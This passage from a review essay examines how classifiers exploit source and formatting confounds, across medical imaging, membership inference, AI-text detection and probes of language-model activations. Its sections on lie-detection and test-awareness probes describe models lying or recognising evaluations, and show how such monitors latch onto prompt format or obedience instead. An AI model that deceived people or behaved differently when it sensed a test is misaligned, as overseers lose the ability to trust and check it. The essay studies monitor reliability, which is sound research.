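| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | wrong | wrong |
| **AUC** | | | **0.86** | **0.93** |

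The last column combines the hospital rule with the pooled model's ability within each hospital, and the result matches the model's score almost exactly. The whole gain from pooling could therefore come from telling the hospitals apart. A doctor at Mount Sinai never has to decide whether a patient there is more likely to have pneumonia than one at the NIH, so the scores within each hospital are the ones that matter.

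Sicker patients can produce part of the same effect. The model trained only on Mount Sinai data scored 0.862 on the pooled test, higher than its score at either hospital alone, although it could not have learned from that data that pneumonia is rarer at the NIH. Mount Sinai's X-rays also showed more disease of other kinds. For example, 46.1% had a label for fluid around the lungs, compared with 11.9% at the NIH.

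Pooling made the internal test a poor guide to how well the model would diagnose patients, but the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't mean that pooling made the model worse elsewhere. Its 0.815 was the highest of the three scores in Indiana, although only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

To isolate the effect of unequal rates, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%, and the same rate for men and women. Only the rate at each hospital changed:

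| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the internal test predicted the external result well. When the rates differed ninefold, which the paper rounds to tenfold, the internal score rose and the external score fell, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. The fall in the external scores is less certain than the rise in the internal ones, because Indiana had few pneumonia cases and each external score could be off by about 0.09 either way. But the scores changed in the same direction in all four unequal sets.

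Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which often differed between hospitals. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into a grid of 49 cells, an average of 36 cells each pointed to the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Each cell's score in a deep network also draws on the area around it, so the evidence may be less spread out than this suggests. The researchers suspect that the network detected differences in acquisition, image processing or compression, but they couldn't determine which.

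Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers found out how the network separated the images only when they looked through them by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air appeared white, and those images also carried distinctive text.

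### COVID-19 X-rays from separate repositories

Mount Sinai and the NIH both had patients with and without pneumonia. But early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on completely confounded collections, where all the positive X-rays came from one repository and all the negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positives were 408 X-rays from a repository that gathers images from journal figures and websites, and their negatives were the NIH's 112,120 X-rays.

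The detectors did very well on new images from these two repositories but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained detectors on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from the same region. These detectors also did well on new images from their own source and badly on images from elsewhere. Although they shared a region, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

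Simpler models had the same gap, which suggests it didn't arise because large networks are more prone to shortcuts. Journals tend to print X-rays with obvious signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the task may also have changed. But counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease didn't close the gap.

Heatmaps of the detectors' decisions sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the journal images, and the image edges. DeGrave and colleagues tested some of these cues by editing the X-rays. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge, a position more typical of the positive images, raised the predicted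 odds.

Even the external scores may be too generous, because some shortcuts work in both collections. In either one, networks could detect a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or from back to front. The direction often reflects how ill someone is, since staff usually X-ray bedridden patients from the front. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They measured the half that disappeared in external tests, but not how much of the remainder depended on such shortcuts. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, where a model may detect the chest tube used to treat the condition. Such a model could work this way at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

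How a dataset is collected seems to affect which cues it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to check for one cue at a time. Sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other cues, such as text or positioning, which this result does not cover.

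Doctors probably diagnosed few patients with such detectors. Most relied on laboratory tests instead. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where DeGrave and colleagues worked, reported evidence that multiple hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### The laboratory's signature on tissue

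Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue. Preserving, cutting, staining and scanning each slice can leave traces in the image. In *Biased data, biased AI* (2023), Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues tested whether networks encode these traces without being trained to. They used 8,579 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive to which about 140 institutions contributed.

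DenseNet and KimiaNet have the same architecture, but DenseNet had learned to recognise everyday objects, while KimiaNet had learned to classify cancers using TCGA slides. Among the 24 largest contributors, a small classifier correctly identified which institution a slide came from 70% of the time using DenseNet's output and 86% of the time using KimiaNet's.

TCGA's institutions supplied different mixtures of cancers, and 57 of them supplied only one type, so recognising the institution would have helped KimiaNet classify cancers during training. KimiaNet might also have identified institutions by first recognising the cancer. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test within each cancer type, and KimiaNet still did better than the network trained on everyday objects in every type, by an average of 14 percentage points. But a network trained on any tissue may represent stains more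 precisely than one trained on everyday objects. The comparison therefore shows that KimiaNet encodes the institution, but not how much it relied on the institution to classify cancers.

Most pathology models now start from a foundation model, a general-purpose encoder trained on large numbers of unlabelled slides. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of them on 2,000 image patches from five medical centres and five types of cancer. A simple classifier using the encoders' output identified the centre with 93 to 99% accuracy, but the cancer with only 69 to 83%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because some patches contained too little information to reveal the cancer. Stronger evidence of the centre's influence comes from the errors of a method that compares each patch with its nearest neighbours.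 When it chose the wrong cancer, the misleading neighbours came disproportionately from the patch's own centre. For the encoder Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from that centre, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, which introduced PathoROB, a benchmark covering 34 medical centres. All 20 encoders they tested had robustness problems. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the centre a patch came from could be identified with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

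Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured whether the centre or the diagnosis is the stronger signal when the two conflict. For each patch, they found the five most similar patches with the same diagnosis from other centres, and the five most similar with a different diagnosis from the same centre. They ignored patches from the same slide. If the average distances to these groups are *d*(diagnosis) and *d*(centre), the patch's margin is

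$$\text{margin}=\frac{d(\text{centre})-d(\text{diagnosis})}{d(\text{centre})+d(\text{diagnosis})}$$

With distances of 0.3 to the same-centre group and 0.2 to the same-diagnosis group, the margin is 0.2. A positive margin means that the diagnosis dominates, and a negative one means that the centre does. These are some of the results on Camelyon, a collection of 20,400 patches of tumour and normal tissue:

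| Encoder | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, medical centre | Median margin | Patches where diagnosis doesn't dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| Midnight-12k | 97.6% | 97.7% | 0.11 | 35.4% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (not trained on pathology) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

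Tumour accuracy alone reveals little about how strongly the centre influences an encoder. Hibou-L was nearly as accurate as Virchow2, yet the centre dominated almost all its patches. But encoders with higher median margins did lose less accuracy when Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which centre and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 on three benchmarks. It was lower, between 0.64 and 0.85, for tests at centres absent from the training data, probably because unfamiliar centres cause other errors too.

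### Has larger pretraining reduced the effect?

Training an encoder on a larger and more varied collection might make it less sensitive to any one laboratory. Kömen and colleagues found some support for this in a correlation of 0.692 between an encoder's robustness and the amount of its training data, as summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench (2025)*. But the encoders also differed in size and training method, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of data.

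The strongest recent result comes from Atlas 2, an encoder with 2 billion parameters trained on 5.5 million slides. Alber, Milbich and colleagues (2026), its developers, tested it on PathoROB in *Atlas 2*. The benchmark's robustness index counts an image's near neighbours of two kinds, those with the same diagnosis from other centres and those with a different diagnosis from the same centre, and gives the percentage that share the diagnosis. On Camelyon, Atlas 2 scored 94.0, Virchow2 79.9 and Phikon-v2 only 1.9. (Several of the developers also helped to create PathoROB.)

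Scale alone may not explain this improvement. The slides came from only three institutions, and the developers also changed their training method. Two much smaller versions of Atlas 2, one with 22 million parameters, were also more robust than the competing models. The developers had trained them to imitate the large model, so a small network can be robust if it learns from a robust one.

Other comparisons suggest that scale is not a dependable remedy. Phikon-v2 was slightly less robust than the original Phikon in tests by de Jong and colleagues and by Grisi and colleagues. Midnight-12k, trained only on TCGA, had the best median margin on two of Grisi and colleagues' three benchmarks, although one of these uses TCGA images, which may have helped it. DINOv2-B, trained on natural images, had a higher median margin on Camelyon than eleven of the twenty pathology encoders, but it was also the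 least accurate at recognising tumours. Training on tissue evidently helps an encoder represent both the tumour and the laboratory, but it doesn't always make the tumour more prominent relative to the laboratory.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance (2026)* cites a controlled study in which neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness to different scanners. Its own experiment suggests that the choice of training examples matters more. After at most 200 training steps on images of matching tissue stained and scanned differently, the average robustness index, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.757 to 0.907 for UNI2-h. The researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so these scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

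Kömen and colleagues also found that vision-language models did comparatively well, but Ramos and colleagues found the reverse for ordinary photographs. Pathology reports might encourage an encoder to discard the stain because they describe the disease instead. That may not explain the difference between the findings, however, since captions of photographs rarely describe the processing either.

A model that retains such traces can still diagnose accurately. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found them encouragingly robust to changes in stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Unlike in Grisi and colleagues' experiment, the stain in such a test need not indicate a particular diagnosis.

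### Patients differ between hospitals too

Removing everything that identifies a hospital would also remove medical information. In Zech and colleagues' data, the average age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The difference in pneumonia rates was therefore partly real. Labelling also contributed, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

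If a developer processed the X-rays so that nothing in them distinguished the two hospitals, any classifier would flag the same share of X-rays at each. Out of 1,000 X-rays from each hospital, 342 at Mount Sinai and 12 at the NIH would show pneumonia. If the classifier flags 342 at each, at least 330 of those at the NIH are false positives. If it flags 12 at each, it misses at least 330 cases at Mount Sinai. The problem is worse under complete confounding, where the source determines the label. As DeGrave and colleagues point out, methods that remove all information about the source can't work in that case, because any sign of the disease also reveals the source.

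In tissue images, too, differences between hospitals can reflect real differences between their patients. Dehkharghanian and colleagues list patient demographics among the likely reasons that networks can identify an institution, and cite Howard and colleagues' finding that survival and gene expression also vary between the institutions that contributed to TCGA. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove information about the medical centre from an encoder's output without introducing bias, because medically relevant properties such as cancer risk probably correlate with the centre. Kömen and colleagues are more optimistic. Without retraining the encoder, they reduced the risk of errors but didn't eliminate it. Researchers who harmonise brain scans from different sites also risk removing medically relevant differences along with the site effects.

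Preparing the same tissue in different ways helps separate the laboratory's effect from the patient's. The fine-tuning study used the PLISM collection, which has 46 types of human tissue and 13 versions of the standard stain, each scanned on seven machines. Before fine-tuning, seven encoders had to find the matching patch among 256 candidates. They succeeded 75 to 98% of the time when only the scanner differed, and 56 to 83% of the time when only the stain did. Patient differences can't explain the failures. The scanners all imaged the same slice, so those errors must come from the scanning. Each stain needed its own slice, and neighbouring slices don't contain exactly the same cells, so a few of the stain errors may reflect real differences in the tissue.

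## Does formatting mislead classifiers of text and model activations?

Text also carries traces of its source. Some websites break lines every 80 characters, and some programs write a non-breaking space where others write an ordinary one. The two spaces look identical but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Collections of text also differ in markup, length and date. A language model reads text as tokens, short chunks of characters, and the tokenizer that produces them may keep or discard such details.

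### Was this text in the training data?

The best-documented case is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a language model's training data. It could help show that a company used copyrighted books, or that a model had trained on the questions in a test. The methods are known as attacks, and most rely on the probabilities the model assigns to the words, because these tend to be higher for text it has trained on.

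To measure an attack's accuracy, researchers need members (texts from the training data) and non-members (texts from outside it). Ideally, both would come from one collection, split at random before training. Developers of large models rarely provide such a split, so many researchers took members from before a model was trained and non-members from afterwards. In WikiMIA, a widely used dataset, the members are Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 and the non-members are from 2023 or later, so a text's date completely determines its label.

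Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested "blind" classifiers that don't use the language model. One rule for WikiMIA labels a text a member if every date in it falls before 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, identified 94.7%. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a similar classifier and found that its most useful words were mostly years.

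Das and colleagues beat the best published result on all eight datasets they examined:

| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
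| arXiv, one month against the next | members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Three of these margins are tiny, and the BookMIA result depends on how the researchers split the data. When no author appeared in both the training and test sets, the blind AUC fell to 0.803, below the attack's 0.880. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from detecting membership, especially since the members were books that GPT-3 was known to have memorised.

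A better blind score doesn't prove that an attack relied on the same cue, but the attack's score is then no evidence of membership. Attacks could easily pick up dates indirectly, because a model trained in 2020 will probably assign a low probability to a description of events in 2023. According to Meeus and colleagues, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that attacks scored higher when members and non-members were further apart in time.

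Matching the dates isn't enough if the formatting still differs. The Gutenberg dataset contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg added the members to its website before February 2019 and the non-members later. In between, the site changed the standard text at the top of its files, for example by ending links in ".html" instead of ".htm". The blind baseline found 55.1% of members using only the first 1,000 characters of each file, but 16.6% using only the text of the books, slightly fewer than the attack. Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of each book, which lowered their classifier's AUC from 0.997 to 0.889. The remaining cues included old spellings and racial slurs, which were less common in the more recent files.

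The non-members in LAION-MI were foreign captions translated into English and selected to be hard to tell from the members on average. But the translation program couldn't produce a non-breaking space. About 0.3% of members contained one and no non-members did, so this invisible character identified those members with certainty.

### What remains when the texts match

Most membership inference attacks fail on properly matched texts. Meeus and colleagues tested a random split of the Pile, a public training collection, and their blind classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55 on its seven parts. They also tried nine attacks on a version of this split from which other researchers had removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, and none did significantly better than chance. But removing overlap can create a confound, because the remaining non-members are unusual. With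 a stricter filter, the blind classifier's AUC reached 0.86 on computer code.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a model saved partway through training. The model's developers had shuffled the training data, so the texts it had already processed and those still to come should differ only by chance. Blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six attacks on five models scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5.

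*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does find a signal, but needs much more computation. It uses more than 4,000 models trained on random halves of a collection to learn how including a text changes a model's predictions. On models that had processed each text once, the usual practice, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on the model's size. For one small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model was trained twice on half as much text. Because the halves were random, dates and formatting can't explain these results.

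Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, chose members from a model's published training data to match their non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52, and the best attack averaged 0.68. The more effective attacks scored 0.86 on purpose-built maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. When the researchers chose members at random instead, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. On one collection of web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised one attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31, so a confound can hide a real signal as well as imitate one.

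When a blind test uses a bag-of-words classifier, a score near 0.5 doesn't rule out a difference in formatting, because the classifier normally ignores line breaks and repeated spaces.

### Line breaks in AI-text detection

Line breaks were the main cue in several datasets for detecting AI-written text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten datasets of scientific writing. Three contained abstracts from arXiv, a website for research papers. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source, typically one every 76 characters, while most of the AI-written ones were long unbroken blocks. In a dataset from the SemEval-2024 contest, every human abstract contained a double space, but only 2% of the AI-written ones did. Classifying abstracts by whether they contain a double space is therefore 99% accurate on that dataset.

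The researchers trained a simple classifier on 27 surface measurements, such as sentence length, punctuation and spacing, and no words. On the three arXiv sets, its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) was between 0.951 and 0.997. When they replaced every line break or run of spaces with one space, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, the scores fell to between 0.729 and 0.752. On the other seven sets, the scores fell by at most 0.027, so most of the ten sets were not much affected.

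Normalisation had a similar effect on RoBERTa, a language model that they trained as a detector on the arXiv sets:

| Training text | Average macro-F1, same set | Average macro-F1, four unrelated sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original formatting | 0.996 | 0.333 |
| Normalised | about 0.77 | 0.652 |

A detector that gives the same answer every time on an evenly mixed test scores 0.333, the average of an F1 of 0.667 for one class and zero for the other. Normalising the training text nearly doubled the score on unrelated sets, to 0.652, but that is still poor, so line breaks weren't the only obstacle.

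DeBERTa, a similar model, scored only 0.687 to 0.773 on the arXiv sets with their original formatting. Its tokenizer discards line breaks and repeated spaces, so it couldn't learn the cue. A developer who compared the two models on these sets would have chosen RoBERTa for a higher score that came from its tokenizer.

Some public detectors respond to line breaks even though they weren't trained on these sets. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave AI-written abstracts the line breaks and spacing of human ones without changing a word. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the AI style. A popular ChatGPT detector had correctly labeled only 32 to 44% of the original abstracts as AI-written. The human formatting changed 42 to 58% of those correct labels to "human", beyond any such changes in the control. On a set where line breaks were more common in AI-written text, the effect was the opposite,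 as expected if the detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing. But the average score of another detector, RADAR, barely changed on the arXiv sets.

It isn't clear how common this fault is. All ten sets contain scientific writing in English. RAID, a broader benchmark, also found formatting differences in its data but estimated that these had little effect on detection. The surface classifier's score on a set didn't predict how badly detectors trained on that set would do elsewhere.

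Unusual Unicode characters can make detectors of AI-written text fail in a different way. *NormDetect* (2026) tested a detector that relies on word probabilities, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of human texts. The detector caught 75.5% of unedited AI-written texts, but only 4.2% when some letters had been swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets and 2.0% when the text contained invisible characters. These edits split words into many more tokens, which changes the probabilities. Normalising the characters raised detection to 56.3% and 62.0%, respectively. This is a lack of robustness rather than a learned shortcut, since the detector hadn't trained on examples in which odd characters marked human writing.

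### Probes for lies

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Developers hope probes can reveal when a model is lying or has recognised that it is being tested. But activations also carry information about the prompt, so a probe can learn the prompt's format or instructions instead, much as a classifier built on a frozen image encoder can learn JPEG settings.

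von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected true answers from models acting as a helpful assistant and false ones from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. In this arrangement the system prompt, the opening instruction that sets the model's role, gives away the label. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both answers placed after the same character's prompt. These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

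| What the probe's training examples contrasted | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Instructions to be honest or deceptive, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements of fact | 0.899 | 0.885 |
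| True and false statements, some after an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probes in the last three rows kept nearly all their accuracy, and they were trained on data in which the prompt alone didn't reveal the label. Training data doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because another probe, trained by a different method on almost the same instructions as the probe in the first row, fell only from 0.921 to 0.824.

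Losing the prompt as a cue should push a probe's score towards 0.5, not below it. The scores of 0.438 and 0.328 suggest that some probes relied on a cue that now favoured the wrong answer. That cue may be obedience, because a true answer disobeys an instruction to play a flat-earther. To test this, the researchers asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. They then compared a right answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the existing probes scored below chance, and the one that had held steady at 0.901 fell to 0.032. The exception had ranked answers in reverse on other tests.

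The researchers' own probe, in the table's last row, scored 1.000. They designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its score of 0.976 on the characters is more informative. Other confounds probably remain. On a different model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones but only 0.171 on the characters.

*Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, found that published deception probes often flagged sarcasm, role-play and translations of deceptive lines as deception, even though the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone. But several probes in the table distinguished true from false answers to the same prompt, so they must have used something in the answers.

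### Probes for awareness of being tested

The evidence is weaker for probes that are supposed to detect whether a model has recognised a test. Their training data usually contrast benchmark questions, often multiple-choice, with ordinary requests from users. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose by rewriting user requests as benchmark questions and adding conversational prompts to stand in for informal tests. The table gives the share of prompts that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests:

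| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Informal tests | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe evidently followed the format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect on it.

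Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the purpose of the prompt, but the probe could instead have learned to recognise the four collections the prompts came from. Each of the four kinds of prompt still had only one label, and the informal tests were the opening lines of conversations from another dataset. The probe also classified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although these are tests too.

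Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the task identical and changed only the words that presented it as a test or as ordinary use. Combining six test wordings with six ordinary-use wordings gave 36 pairs, each of which produced a different probe. Noël scored the probes on four models of increasing size. The scores tended to rise with model size for 21 pairs and to fall for the other 15. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results lie within the range of trends across these pairs. Four models is a small sample, but the trend also changed direction with the wording in two other model families.

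The prompts used for scoring are also confounded, because the tests are multiple-choice questions and the rest are real user requests. Word counts alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.993. Noël also scrambled the labels behind one study's published probes, so that the labels no longer carried information about testing. The resulting probes still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. The score is the largest distance from an AUC of 0.5 at any layer of the model, so even a meaningless probe scores above zero. Another study found that scores rise with model size across 15 models. The one correction Noël could apply to this finding lowered the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56.

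*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and argues that this makes its probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching removes the crudest format cues, but Noël's pairs contained identical tasks, and the resulting probes still depended heavily on the wording around those tasks.

Neither Devbunova nor Noël claims that models can't recognise tests. A model might recognise a test by its multiple-choice format, so a probe that responds to the format could be detecting the same cue the model uses. Researchers could investigate this by changing only the format and checking whether the model's behaviour changes along with the probe's score.

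## How can you test whether a model relies on the encoding?

A model relies on a cue if changing only that cue changes the model's output. The easiest tests change nothing and show only that a cue is available, either because the files' properties predict the label or because the data can be used to identify their source. A model may still ignore an available cue, so testing for reliance requires an intervention. The tests below are roughly in order of increasing effort.

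### Predicting the label from metadata

Without using the model, a developer can first train a small classifier on properties such as file size, dimensions, quality factor or duration, and check whether it can predict the label. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) did this in *Label leakage through file headers* for five public mammography collections, using only each image's width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio. They decided that a study should stop for investigation if the AUC exceeded 0.60.

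In KAU-BCMD, a mammogram collection from King Abdulaziz University, these four numbers separated suspicious images from negative ones with an AUC of 1.0000 in the researchers' own copy and 0.979 in a public one. The 1,865 negative images came in three sizes that none of the 126 suspicious images had. Even with every image resized to 224 × 224 pixels, four simple measures of sharpness and contrast still gave AUCs of 0.86 and 0.85.

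A positive result shows that a property unrelated to the disease predicts the label, but not that a network trained on the images would use that property. Toufah and colleagues didn't measure whether one would. The property may also carry some real information. In CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned films, image dimensions gave an average AUC of 0.654, but they may partly reflect breast size.

A negative result rules out only the properties tested. All images in CMMD, a Chinese collection, have the same dimensions, so dimensions alone gave an AUC of exactly 0.5. But CMMD has two parts, and the second contains 57% of the malignant cases and only 2% of the benign ones, so knowing which part a case belongs to gives an AUC of 0.775. The researchers then kept only the first part, which passed the checks on dimensions and texture. They later found that the serial number in each patient's identifier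 predicted the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.993, because the collection lists patients in long runs with the same diagnosis. A network can't read the identifier from the pixels, but if the order follows the date of the scan, the images might contain a trace of that order, which the researchers didn't test for.

These checks are cheap. Reading the headers of 10,229 files took about four minutes, and training the classifier takes seconds. (The researchers work for a company that develops mammography software, and two of them are named on a related patent application.)

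### Predicting the source from the data

The second test is to train a classifier to predict the hospital, device, website or compression setting from the data, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals. If the classifier succeeds, the trace survives preprocessing. If it succeeds from a frozen model's output, the model also encodes the trace. If it fails, it may only have been too weak to find the trace.

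In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) reuse Ramos and colleagues' tests to measure separately how strongly a network encodes processing and camera traces and how much those traces interfere with recognising the subject. They trained networks on versions of ImageNet in which a chosen share of each subject's images had a JPEG setting specific to that subject. Both measures rose as that share grew. In a second experiment, with captioned photographs and camera settings, a stronger correlation consistently increased interference, but the results for encoding were inconclusive.

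Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, show how much the information a model encodes can differ from the information it uses. They trained a chest X-ray classifier to predict patients' age as a second task, and rewarded or penalised success at it to make the network encode more or less information about age. They then checked whether the classifier's errors on the disease became more or less dependent on age. The same logic applies to traces of the recording conditions.

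In one comparison, all the networks encoded age about equally well, to within roughly nine years on average. Performance differed by only 1.6% per decade of patient age in networks trained on balanced data, but by 47% in those trained on data in which patients with the disease were 11 years older. Measuring how strongly a network encoded age would not have shown which group it belonged to.

A skin-disease model strongly encoded age and detected acne less well in older patients, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on that disparity. The researchers concluded that a shortcut wasn't the cause. This conclusion is less secure than the first, because the correlation between encoding and disparity was −0.177, not much weaker than the −0.224 that they counted as shortcut learning in the original X-ray data.

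### Removing the signal and keeping the recording

In the third test, the developer removes what the model is supposed to recognise and keeps the rest, such as silence, image borders or background. What the result shows depends on whether the developer trains a new model on what remains or tests the existing model on it.

PlantVillage contains 54,305 photographs of leaves in 38 classes, and published networks identify the plant and its disease with more than 98% accuracy. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) trained a new, simple classifier on only eight pixels from each photograph, taken from the corners and the midpoints of the sides. It was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. The same method reached only 11.7% on handwritten digits, where chance is 10%. The background therefore predicts the class in PlantVillage, but this doesn't establish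 that the published networks use it.

*Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) instead tested networks trained on whole agricultural images by giving them patches that were mostly background. Accuracy was above chance on six of eight datasets. On one of them, OpenSprayer, it was 70.2%, compared with 93.4% on whole images. This shows that the networks had learned something about the backgrounds, unless the patches still contained enough of the plant to classify them. But a network may use the background far more when it has nothing else to use than when the plant is in view.

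A low score on images with the objects covered is reassuring only about the part of the image still visible. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports that networks scored about 14% when a uniform blue covered the objects, and that training on the covered images didn't help. The backgrounds evidently revealed little, but this test can't detect differences in lighting or focus within the objects' own pixels. Masks can also add cues. *Noise or Signal* (2020) criticises an earlier dataset for covering objects with large black rectangles, which introduced a new bias.

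Controlled recording conditions don't prevent the problem. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a comparison in which small, seemingly blank patches of background predicted the class in every benchmark tested. The effect was larger in collections photographed in controlled settings than in those gathered from the web.

### Giving one bird another bird's background

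Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic acoustic identification of individual animals*, combined a background test with an intervention. They trained classifiers to recognise individual chiffchaffs, tree pipits and little owls by their calls. These birds keep to territories, so the background sounds in a recording can reveal which bird is calling.

The researchers first tested the classifiers on stretches in which the bird was silent. The AUC was close to 0.7 for chiffchaffs recorded a day after the training recordings, and at chance for tree pipits recorded weeks later in the same season.

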